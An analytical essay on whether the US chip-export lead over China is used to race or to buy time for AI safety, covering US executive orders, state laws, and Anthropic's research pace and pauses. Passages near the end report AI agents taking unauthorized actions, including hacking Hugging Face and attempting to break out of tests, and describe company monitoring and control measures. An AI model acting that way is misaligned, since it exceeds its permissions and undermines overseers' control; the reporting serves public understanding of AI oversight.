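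The profit argument has better evidence. Xiao Qian and Science and Technology Daily pointed to Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Fudan researchers pointed to the timing of Anthropic's pause proposal, which came three days after the company filed confidentially to go public. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said Anthropic was selling investors a story about a market that could exceed $30 trillion. But the account's main complaint was that a company convinced it was saving humanity had come to stand for overreach, surveillance and hegemony.

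But a company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer. Fudan University's researchers write that safety claims and commercial interests "can reinforce each other". If compulsory tests drive out small competitors and also catch dangerous models, Anthropic gains, as does everyone those models might have harmed, while people who wanted the small competitors' cheap models lose. Profit and containment can also conflict. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its two newest models. The company could not separate those users from the rest, so it withdrew the models from all its customers.

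Xiang Ligang overstated the contradiction, since the US signed arms-control treaties with the Soviet Union during the Cold War while denying it advanced technology. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, put the objection better. If Washington wants Beijing to cooperate on the safety of frontier AI while restricting its access to frontier compute, she told the Associated Press, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Her question is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the US lead as leverage, but it matters much less to anyone who wants the lead as a buffer, because a buffer does not need Beijing's agreement.

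Any one of the four arguments could be true while the other three are false. Only the use-of-lead reply is correct if American developers race even though everyone who asks for controls on safety grounds is sincere, no AI company gains from the controls, and Beijing joins in safety work while they are in force. If a law does slow those developers down, the use-of-lead reply is false, but any one of the others could still be true. The cover argument is true if officials used safety as a pretext for holding China back. The profit argument is true if the officials were honest but one company backed the law because its smaller American rivals could not afford to comply. Xiang is right about cooperation and containment if everybody's motives are good but Beijing refuses to discuss safety until the controls end.

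Evidence for one argument can still strengthen or weaken another. Evidence for the profit argument makes racing more likely, because a company that mainly wants profit is less likely to give up sales for safety. But if Liu Shaoshan is right that companies exaggerate the danger, then alignment needs less time and racing does less harm, which weakens the use-of-lead reply because it works only if the danger is real. If Amodei is only pretending to want cooperation, as the cover argument implies, he isn't contradicting himself by asking for containment.

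### What counts as racing

Ma Jihua's remark that companies will "keep running" could mean several things. There are at least three ways to tell whether a developer is using its lead to race, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same company.

The simplest measure is absolute pace, or how fast the developer's models become more capable. Test scores such as Epoch AI's index track this roughly. If a company has a longer lead and its models improve at least as fast as before, it is not slowing down. But pace depends partly on luck. A company may speed up without trying harder because it happened to find a better algorithm, or slow down without becoming more careful because it ran out of electricity.

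Another measure is the share of effort that goes to safety, counted in staff, money or compute. This shows priorities better than pace does, but it is easy to manipulate because much work serves both safety and product development. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company could raise its safety share simply by reclassifying such work as safety.

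The third test is willingness to delay. A developer passes if it holds back a more capable model when its safety work isn't ready, even though it loses money or part of its lead by waiting. Delaying a release is different from delaying development. In April, for example, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public and gave access to about 40 organisations, according to researchers at Fudan University. That limited who could misuse the model, but Anthropic had already built it and could carry on to the next one.

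Suppose a company does 100 units of work a year, 90 on capabilities and 10 on safety. It is 510 units of capability work away from a dangerous model, and needs 90 units of safety work to make that model safe. At this rate the company builds the dangerous model in about five years and eight months, but takes nine years to finish the safety work.

Then the company triples its budget and raises the safety share from 10 to 15 percent, so each year it does 255 units of work on capabilities and 45 on safety. Its capability work has nearly tripled, so it is racing if judged by absolute pace, but it has become more careful if judged by share of effort. The dangerous model and the safety work now both take two years, so the company has solved its problem, but a critic who looked only at pace would still condemn it.

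The example assumes that more money always makes safety work go faster. Some safety work may take a fixed time, because researchers have to watch how models behave in use and legislators have to write rules. If that part takes three years whatever the budget, the faster company reaches the dangerous model a year too early, while the slower one would have had time to spare. The faster company can't make up the missing year by spending more on safety, so it has to wait.

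So willingness to delay matters most here, and the other two measures are evidence about it. A company that stops for a year when the two years are up has used its lead for safety, however fast it went before. If it carries on, it has been racing all along, even with its larger safety budget. Stopping would put its lead at risk, because a rival seven months behind that kept going would be five months ahead by the end of the year.

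The Chinese statements also mostly concern delay. Ma predicted that no company would accept a delay, and the Fudan researchers noted that Anthropic did not accept one. None of the speakers measured how much of any American company's effort goes to safety. Lu and Cai also wrote about priorities, but they meant a government's priorities. A government trains no frontier models and can delay a model only by making a company wait.

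## What Washington did with the lead

The main evidence for the argument that the US uses its lead to race is that Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's order on AI safety, within hours of returning to office on 20 January 2025. Lu and Cai cited this when they wrote that his administration put competitive advantage above safety. The strength of this evidence depends on what the order had required developers to do.

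### Biden's order and its revocation

Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023. Most of its instructions were for federal agencies, but a few were binding on companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some power over industry, to make developers of the largest models tell the Commerce Department what they were training or planned to train, how they protected their models from theft, and how the models had done in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each cluster.

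The reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Few released models, if any, had passed that threshold when Trump revoked the order. Commerce began collecting reports in early 2024 and proposed a rule to make them quarterly, but never finalized it.

The Washington Times (2025) described the revocation of the order as undoing "government-imposed constraints" on AI. The order constrained frontier developers only lightly. A company could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day, because the order gave officials no power to stop it. Revoking it therefore ended no requirement to wait for safety work, but the government lost advance knowledge of what companies were building, which it would need if it ever wanted to make them wait.

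Trump's replacement, Executive Order 14179, came three days later. It set a US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and required officials to identify and undo any actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with that policy. It placed no new requirements on developers. The AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tests models, survived and was renamed CAISI in June 2025. Companies could still give it their models voluntarily.

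Some who welcomed the revocation said they wanted faster AI development. The Washington Times quoted Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who blamed the old order on "AI doomers & decels" ("decels" are people who want to slow AI development). He thought most of AI's problems required "an ability to innovate faster".

Lu and Cai partly blamed competition from cheap Chinese models for Washington's deregulation, but the timing of this first step does not fit that explanation. In July 2024, six months before DeepSeek released its R1 model, the Republican platform promised to repeal the order. R1 came out on the day of the revocation, and David Sacks of the White House said it showed that "the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right. A more general fear of China may have contributed to the repeal. Still, if a shrinking lead did not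 cause it, there is less reason to expect a growing lead to reverse it.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, opens by declaring that the US is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, lists the plan's deregulatory side: reducing regulatory barriers, approving infrastructure faster, discouraging state rules, and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon.

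The plan also called for tighter chip enforcement. Officials were to look into building location checks into advanced chips, to detect any that ended up in China, and to extend controls to more components of chipmaking machines. Zhou Mi's summary, that Trump loosened the rules at home and kept them for exports to China, was fair the day after the plan was published.

Other passages in the plan fit the Chinese account less well, because much of the work they propose is alignment research or close to it. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), methods of controlling AI systems, and robustness (how well a system holds up when someone tries to trick it). It also asks agencies to develop better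 ways of evaluating AI and assigns CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The White House said it wanted this research because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The research was therefore meant to help the government adopt AI, though it could also make AI safer. The plan was also a list of recommendations without a budget. If agencies carried it out, Washington could say it had raised the share of effort going to safety. But the plan didn't require anyone to wait for the results, so it wouldn't hold back a dangerous model that took two years to build if the interpretability research took five.

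The plan may also have made caution harder in China. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said its first line made things very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is only one conversation, but supporters of the buying-time argument seldom consider this kind of drawback.

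### The states

Washington also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred them from enforcing most AI rules for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump tried to do part of the same thing by executive order, which cannot repeal state laws. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

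States passed laws anyway. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden had used. The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All developers covered by the law must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December, about a week after Trump's order. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

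OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so the state's law restored much of the disclosure that the federal revocation had ended. The federal record alone makes American developers look less regulated than they were.

But these are disclosure laws. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing before release and forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill in September 2024, when Biden was still president, so the reluctance to make companies wait was not limited to Trump or his party. Newsom objected that the bill singled out large models regardless of their use.

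### Two orders in June 2026

In 2026 the federal government did begin to ask developers for time to test their models. On 2 June Trump signed an order meant to reduce the cybersecurity risks from models such as Anthropic's Mythos. It created a voluntary programme for the government to test powerful models 30 days before their public release. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes the order as a slightly slimmer version of one that Trump had cancelled two weeks earlier, hours before the signing ceremony. The first version had allowed 90 days. Trump told reporters that the US was leading China and everybody else, and he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

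The president cited the US lead as his reason for refusing a modest safety measure, which is the best single piece of evidence for the Chinese argument.

The 90-day version was a modest measure because developers can keep building while the government tests a finished model. It would have pushed release dates back once, by three months, without slowing the work behind them. A company seven months ahead of its Chinese rivals would have seemed only four months ahead to customers, but its lead in the laboratory would have stayed the same. If Trump thought even this gave up too much, he would hardly have accepted the six-month slowdown in Amodei's example. But he did sign the 30-day version, so he was willing to give up something, though a company in a hurry can stay out of the programme.

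Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Trump's reason was mistaken. For four years China has had the most burdensome AI regulations in the world, and in that time it largely caught up. Before release, a Chinese developer has to ask its model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, and the model has to give "correct" answers to at least 90 percent of them. Some companies waited months for approval when the rules were new. Sheehan attributes China's progress to talent, capital and computing power rather than to the rules, but he argues that the rules did not prevent it.

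That is a good answer to anyone who says a month of testing will give China the lead. It is less useful for judging a real slowdown, because the Chinese rules were mainly for censorship and delayed releases rather than development.

The second order came on 12 June, ten days after the government asked companies for 30 days of voluntary testing in the name of security. This time the Commerce Department required Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its two newest models, and the company withdrew them from everyone. Washington could evidently keep a finished frontier model off the market. But the order restricted only who could use the models. It would have let Americans keep using them, and it did not stop Anthropic from training their successors.

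### The September accord

On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He said the US was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also said winning would help to address the risks. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", without naming any, and blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never happen.

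Trump came closest to the buying-time argument when he presented winning as a way to handle the risks. He kept the claim that a lead is good for safety but dropped the idea of slowing down, which was supposed to explain why. Without it, someone would have to explain what the winner would do differently after winning.

Congress had no answer either. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" and one big meeting with industry leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said Congress should act at once so that "we can slow down" the pace of development. Neither proposed a concrete measure. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged that Congress was divided and inactive, and that significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident.

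Instead, Trump got a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence") with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its terms. Each company should:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into computer systems in unintended ways
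- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too
- have a committee of independent board members oversee the whole arrangement and make sure that problems get fixed

The accord raises the possibility of turning these measures into law, but it creates no legal duty now. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that the companies should police themselves.

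In some ways the accord asks for more than Biden's order, which required companies to report tests. The accord also calls for outside auditors and covers alignment by name. A diligent board committee might refuse to release a model until the company had fixed a fault the auditors found. But the accord does not specify which faults are serious enough to stop a release, and nobody can take a company to court for ignoring the accord. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), which summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

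### What Trump would and wouldn't do with China

Xi Jinping visited the White House five days before the accord. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both in a statement that gave few details. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

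Such a hotline could be valuable. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese computers without being told to, Washington could explain that before Beijing took it for an attack. But the hotline doesn't give either side a reason to build more slowly.

Trump told reporters on 26 September that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" on AI, and he compared fears about the technology to the "hoaxes" of global warming and Russian interference (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, Al Jazeera, 2026). He also said that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the US was leading by a lot. In Al Jazeera's account he seems to have meant the people calling for brakes, but in *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (Reuters, 2026) he seems to have meant the Chinese. He rejected joint work with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it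 up to each other."

Trump's officials went on arranging some cooperation with China even though he had seemed to rule it out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on keeping it under human control. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation, but its account describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out.

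The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a similar but narrower statement about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump accepted talks, a hotline and perhaps some exchange of test methods, but rejected anything that might bind American developers or share their technology. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, gave the general reason in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

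Trump treated being ahead as a reason not to bargain. That is awkward for people who see the lead as leverage and expect Washington to trade some of it for limits on AI.

### Why Washington said it wanted the controls

None of this breaks a promise, because Washington never said it would use the lead to make AI safe.

When the Commerce Department published the controls in October 2022, it said China could use advanced chips to build weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), speed up military decisions, and abuse human rights. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described the wider policy in a speech three weeks earlier. He said the US had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Slowing down would conflict with that aim because it would use up some of the lead.

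Some of the officials behind the controls thought about catastrophic risk from AI. Transformer, drawing on a report in Wired, traces the key work to a small group that included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra, who later gave Anthropic's testimony to the Senate. They may have hoped privately that the controls would buy time for safety. But according to Transformer, Biden's administration came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) was close and that the first country to get it would gain lasting dominance, which implies using the lead to get there first.

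Still, the Biden administration had both export controls and the beginnings of a system for monitoring frontier developers. A later government could have used the two together to slow AI development, but the revocation made that harder.

Under Trump the stated reasons moved further from safety. The Action Plan justifies keeping compute from adversaries as a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security". Sacks thought the US would win if the world ran on American technology, which is an argument for selling chips, and the administration did allow some sales to China. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent general intelligence "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". An official who believes that sees no approaching danger and so has no reason to buy time. BIS restricted the renting of chips abroad in November 2026, after the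 administration had begun discussing AI's risks with Beijing, but the reason it gave was consistency with the existing limits on shipping them.

### What the charge of misuse amounts to

Suppose a woman votes for a road toll because she hopes the council will spend the money on a hospital, though the council has always said it would build more roads. When it builds the roads, it hasn't cheated her, but she can't go on defending the toll as a way to get a hospital.

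Western safety advocates who support chip controls are in much the same position as that voter. US officials wanted the lead for military and economic advantage, said so, and used it that way, so the charge that Washington misused the lead doesn't show bad faith. The charge is much stronger as an objection to the buying-time argument, which depends on the US slowing down. By early December 2026, no federal rule required a developer to hold back a model until its safety work was ready.

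A critic could also say that a government ought to protect people from dangerous AI whether or not it has promised to. That seems right, but the US would have the same duty if it had no lead and had never restricted chip exports. Chinese critics can therefore make this complaint about regulation without mentioning the controls.

Amodei predicted that a longer lead would make regulation easier. In January 2025 Sacks defended deregulation by arguing that China was close behind. In 2026 Trump resisted a slowdown by arguing that the US was far ahead and should stay there. A longer lead weakens Sacks's argument, as Amodei expected, but not Trump's, because the US would still have a lead to protect.

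Amodei could fairly answer that nobody has yet seen what Congress would do with a two-year lead, and that Trump is only one politician. Jeffries considered the same lead in September and wanted to slow down. But supporters of the controls now have to explain why a future government would reason like Jeffries when the current one told the companies to police themselves.

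## What American AI companies did with the lead

Because Washington has left AI companies to regulate themselves, the companies largely decide whether to use the American lead for safety or speed. The best evidence of what they chose comes from Anthropic, which let outsiders measure its pace. Its chief executive is also the main advocate of the argument that chip controls buy time, so Anthropic should be the American company most likely to have slowed down.

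### How fast Anthropic is going

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, had staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Its staff did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

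METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. METR was far from certain, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of its case rests on Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR thought this ratio might be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

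Readers can't check the rest of the case because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it said this information could accelerate other developers. A company might keep such information secret to protect its position or to avoid speeding up the whole field.

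METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so the gains had to come from better software. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but not on this project. To double overall progress, software would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and if compute and labour matter equally, labour would have to grow to between four and nine times its old level. Since good ideas get harder to find, Cotra settled on roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about 12 times.

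Tadepalli (2026) objected, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute for experiments. He used a simple model:

rate of software progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

In this model, tripling software progress through labour alone takes about 7.4 times as much labour. If experiment compute also triples, labour only has to triple. Tadepalli concluded that AI accounted for less than half of the acceleration. If he is right, Chinese developers will struggle to match that acceleration even with equally good AI researchers, because they have far less compute for experiments. The chip controls would then be widening the lead, though the scores of released models don't yet show it.

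A company can speed up through luck, but luck doesn't explain much here, because Anthropic chose to hand research over to its models. In August, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic published. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own. (Claude also did the grading, so the percentages may be off.)

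Anthropic's safety rulebook, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they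 might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

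By absolute pace, then, Anthropic has been racing. The faster pace also makes the lead less useful for safety, because if models improve twice as fast, safety researchers have to deal with twice as much change during a seven-month lead. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If that is even roughly right, seven months is more than half of the time left.

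### How much effort goes to safety

In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how the company divides its compute. Safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research carried out by AI systems used about 12 percent.

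The company warned that 6 percent does not measure its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. That is reasonable, since some oversight depends on people more than chips. For example, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week for a closer look, and staff review the 50 or so that seem most urgent. Still, one week's figure from the company itself is weak evidence. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

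*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has committed $895.4 billion to compute. That total includes the chips used to answer customers' questions, so the 6 percent should not be applied to it either. The third-quarter loss does show how badly Anthropic wants compute. After an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter, it accepted a loss to get more chips at short notice.

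Starting in April, Anthropic also transferred about 150 product engineers to security work, Fortune (2026) reported. It assigned security and safeguards work to some researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and its product teams stopped developing new features for a time. Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its usual work. In November, the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to projects such as alignment.

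The November transfer is better evidence of caution than the April one, because taking people off pretraining slows progress on the next model. Security engineers protect a company's trade secrets as well as the public, so a company that cared only about profit might have hired them anyway. But neither number is given as a share of the workforce, and both moves may be temporary.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised much more than 6 percent. Over four years, it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Less than a year later, both team leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI may well spend more on safety today than it did then, but a percentage that a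 company promises in advance is weaker evidence than one it reports afterwards.

Comparing Anthropic's 6 percent with a figure from OpenAI or Google DeepMind is useful only if the companies count the same work as safety. Google, for instance, would have to separate spending on DeepMind's alignment research from spending on security for products such as Search and Gmail.

### Pauses and releases

In 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause alone, arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the careless ones end up in front. It still promised to delay if it was clearly ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

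The new policy applies the buying-time argument to a single company, which will slow down only if it has a lead. It lets the company judge whether that lead is big enough. Voluntary policies without firm promises are a poor basis for predicting that a company will stop, but they can still do some good, since a practice that most developers already follow is easier to turn into law.

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have a way to slow or pause AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. *When AI builds itself*, a paper the company published that day, warned that AI able to design its own successors could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Anthropic would pause only if other laboratories at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, rather than private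 companies acting alone, should make the rules.

Five days later Anthropic released a new flagship, Claude Fable 5. It came first on all the main benchmarks, and for a short while no rival offered the public a better model, according to The Next Web.

The release is weaker evidence of racing than it seems, though the timing looks bad and Chinese critics made much of it. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos, the model Anthropic had kept from the public in April, with guardrails to block dangerous requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic had built the underlying model before it called for a pause, and it had held back a public version for about two months while it was losing sales. The release does show how little a lead among American companies may change. Anthropic's own policy required it to be ahead before it would delay development, and it was briefly ahead but kept developing.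 It could say that a few weeks at the top of public rankings is not enough of a lead to allow a delay, since its rivals also had unreleased models.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work in the summer after their AI agents acted without authorization, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in July. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and for several weeks it stopped training those models in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. Most of this training had resumed by September, though some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better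 monitoring.

The companies used the time to fix specific faults. OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and pause the model automatically if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test and ends the task. These were real delays for safety, since the companies held back until the safety work was ready. But they stopped because something had already gone wrong. The buying-time argument requires developers to stop before that happens, because the first serious failure of a much more powerful model might be impossible to repair.

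On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment" (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted this latest delay. Anthropic will extend it if the safety work is not good enough by January (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*).

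Anthropic's delay is the best evidence against Ma Jihua's prediction that no company would slow down. It delayed development, not just a release, before any other company had agreed to do the same. This went beyond what it had told investors a month earlier in its October filing, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read as saying that Anthropic would not pace its development unless the whole industry did. He also found that its core business plan was to have AI build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Anthropic has delayed a step in that plan but has not dropped the plan.

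Six weeks is also short relative to how much Anthropic has sped up. If the company now works twice as fast as it used to, six weeks of its work equals about 12 weeks at the old rate. Over the previous year, it had gained roughly 52 weeks of extra progress. So even if all its research stopped for those six weeks, the delay would cancel less than a quarter of that gain.

Anthropic's smaller research projects continue during the delay, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026). If its researchers find better training methods in those six weeks, the January run will produce a stronger model than the November run would have, and the company will have lost less than six weeks. The transfer of 100 people to safety work makes this less likely, because fewer people are left to look for those methods.

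Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help to build the next one, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The wait slows progress only slightly, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 20 percent faster, they would lose less than three days' work by waiting two weeks for it. The rule is more useful for testing, since it gives the company two weeks to find out whether the new model is inclined to tamper with its successor before the model has the opportunity.

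### Anthropic and the rest of the industry

Amodei says he helped found Anthropic partly to show that a developer could be careful and still succeed. His November essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which some job candidates choose Anthropic because of its good safety practices, and rivals then copy those practices to avoid losing staff. If a company with that purpose doubled its pace and then held back for six weeks, it would be surprising to find much more restraint at companies that talk less about safety.

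A problem with this argument is that Anthropic's purpose also gives it a reason to race. Amodei thinks the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, and he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A company that only wanted profit could settle for second place if it paid well, but Anthropic believes the world is safer when Anthropic is first, so it may push harder than some rivals with fewer scruples. METR's lower figure for all developers together, 1.4 times the old pace, would fit this, although it also fits the explanations METR gave.

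Anthropic may also look unusual because it discloses more. Its critics can quote the 6 percent and the missed threshold because the company published one and let METR examine the other. OpenAI also let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spend three weeks at the company looking for weaknesses in its monitoring of its own AI agents, and they found some, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this.

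The other companies' known conduct does not suggest that they are more patient. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic later reasoned similarly about pausing alone. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety document about three weeks later. It called the release experimental, but the public could already use the model. These are small cases from 2025, and Google in particular may have become more careful since, but they show that Anthropic is not the only company under pressure to keep up.

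The American lead over China depends on whichever American company has the best model, so Anthropic's six-week wait does not necessarily use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. If OpenAI keeps training while Anthropic waits, the United States stays about as far ahead of China as before, and Anthropic loses ground to OpenAI. If OpenAI was only a month behind, a two-year lead over China would not have reduced that loss.

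This gives some support to Amodei's view that only a law could make American companies use the lead together. It is also why the November delay only slightly weakens the use-of-lead reply. Ma was wrong that no company would slow down, but the reply depends only on the weaker claim that American companies, left to themselves, use most of the lead to improve capabilities. They did so for nearly all of 2026, and Anthropic's research sped up while its chief executive warned that it should slow down. Amodei hopes other companies will copy the delay. If OpenAI and Google do, and Anthropic extends its own in January because the safety work isn't finished, the companies will have begun to use the lead as he said they could.

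## Whether a promise to spend a lead on safety can be believed

Anthropic's six-week delay shows what one company did when the US was about seven months ahead. Supporters of the controls need people to believe that the US as a whole would slow down if it were two years ahead. The record of 2025 and 2026 can't settle that prediction, because the US has not yet had such a lead. Theory can at least show what would have to be true for the US to slow down.

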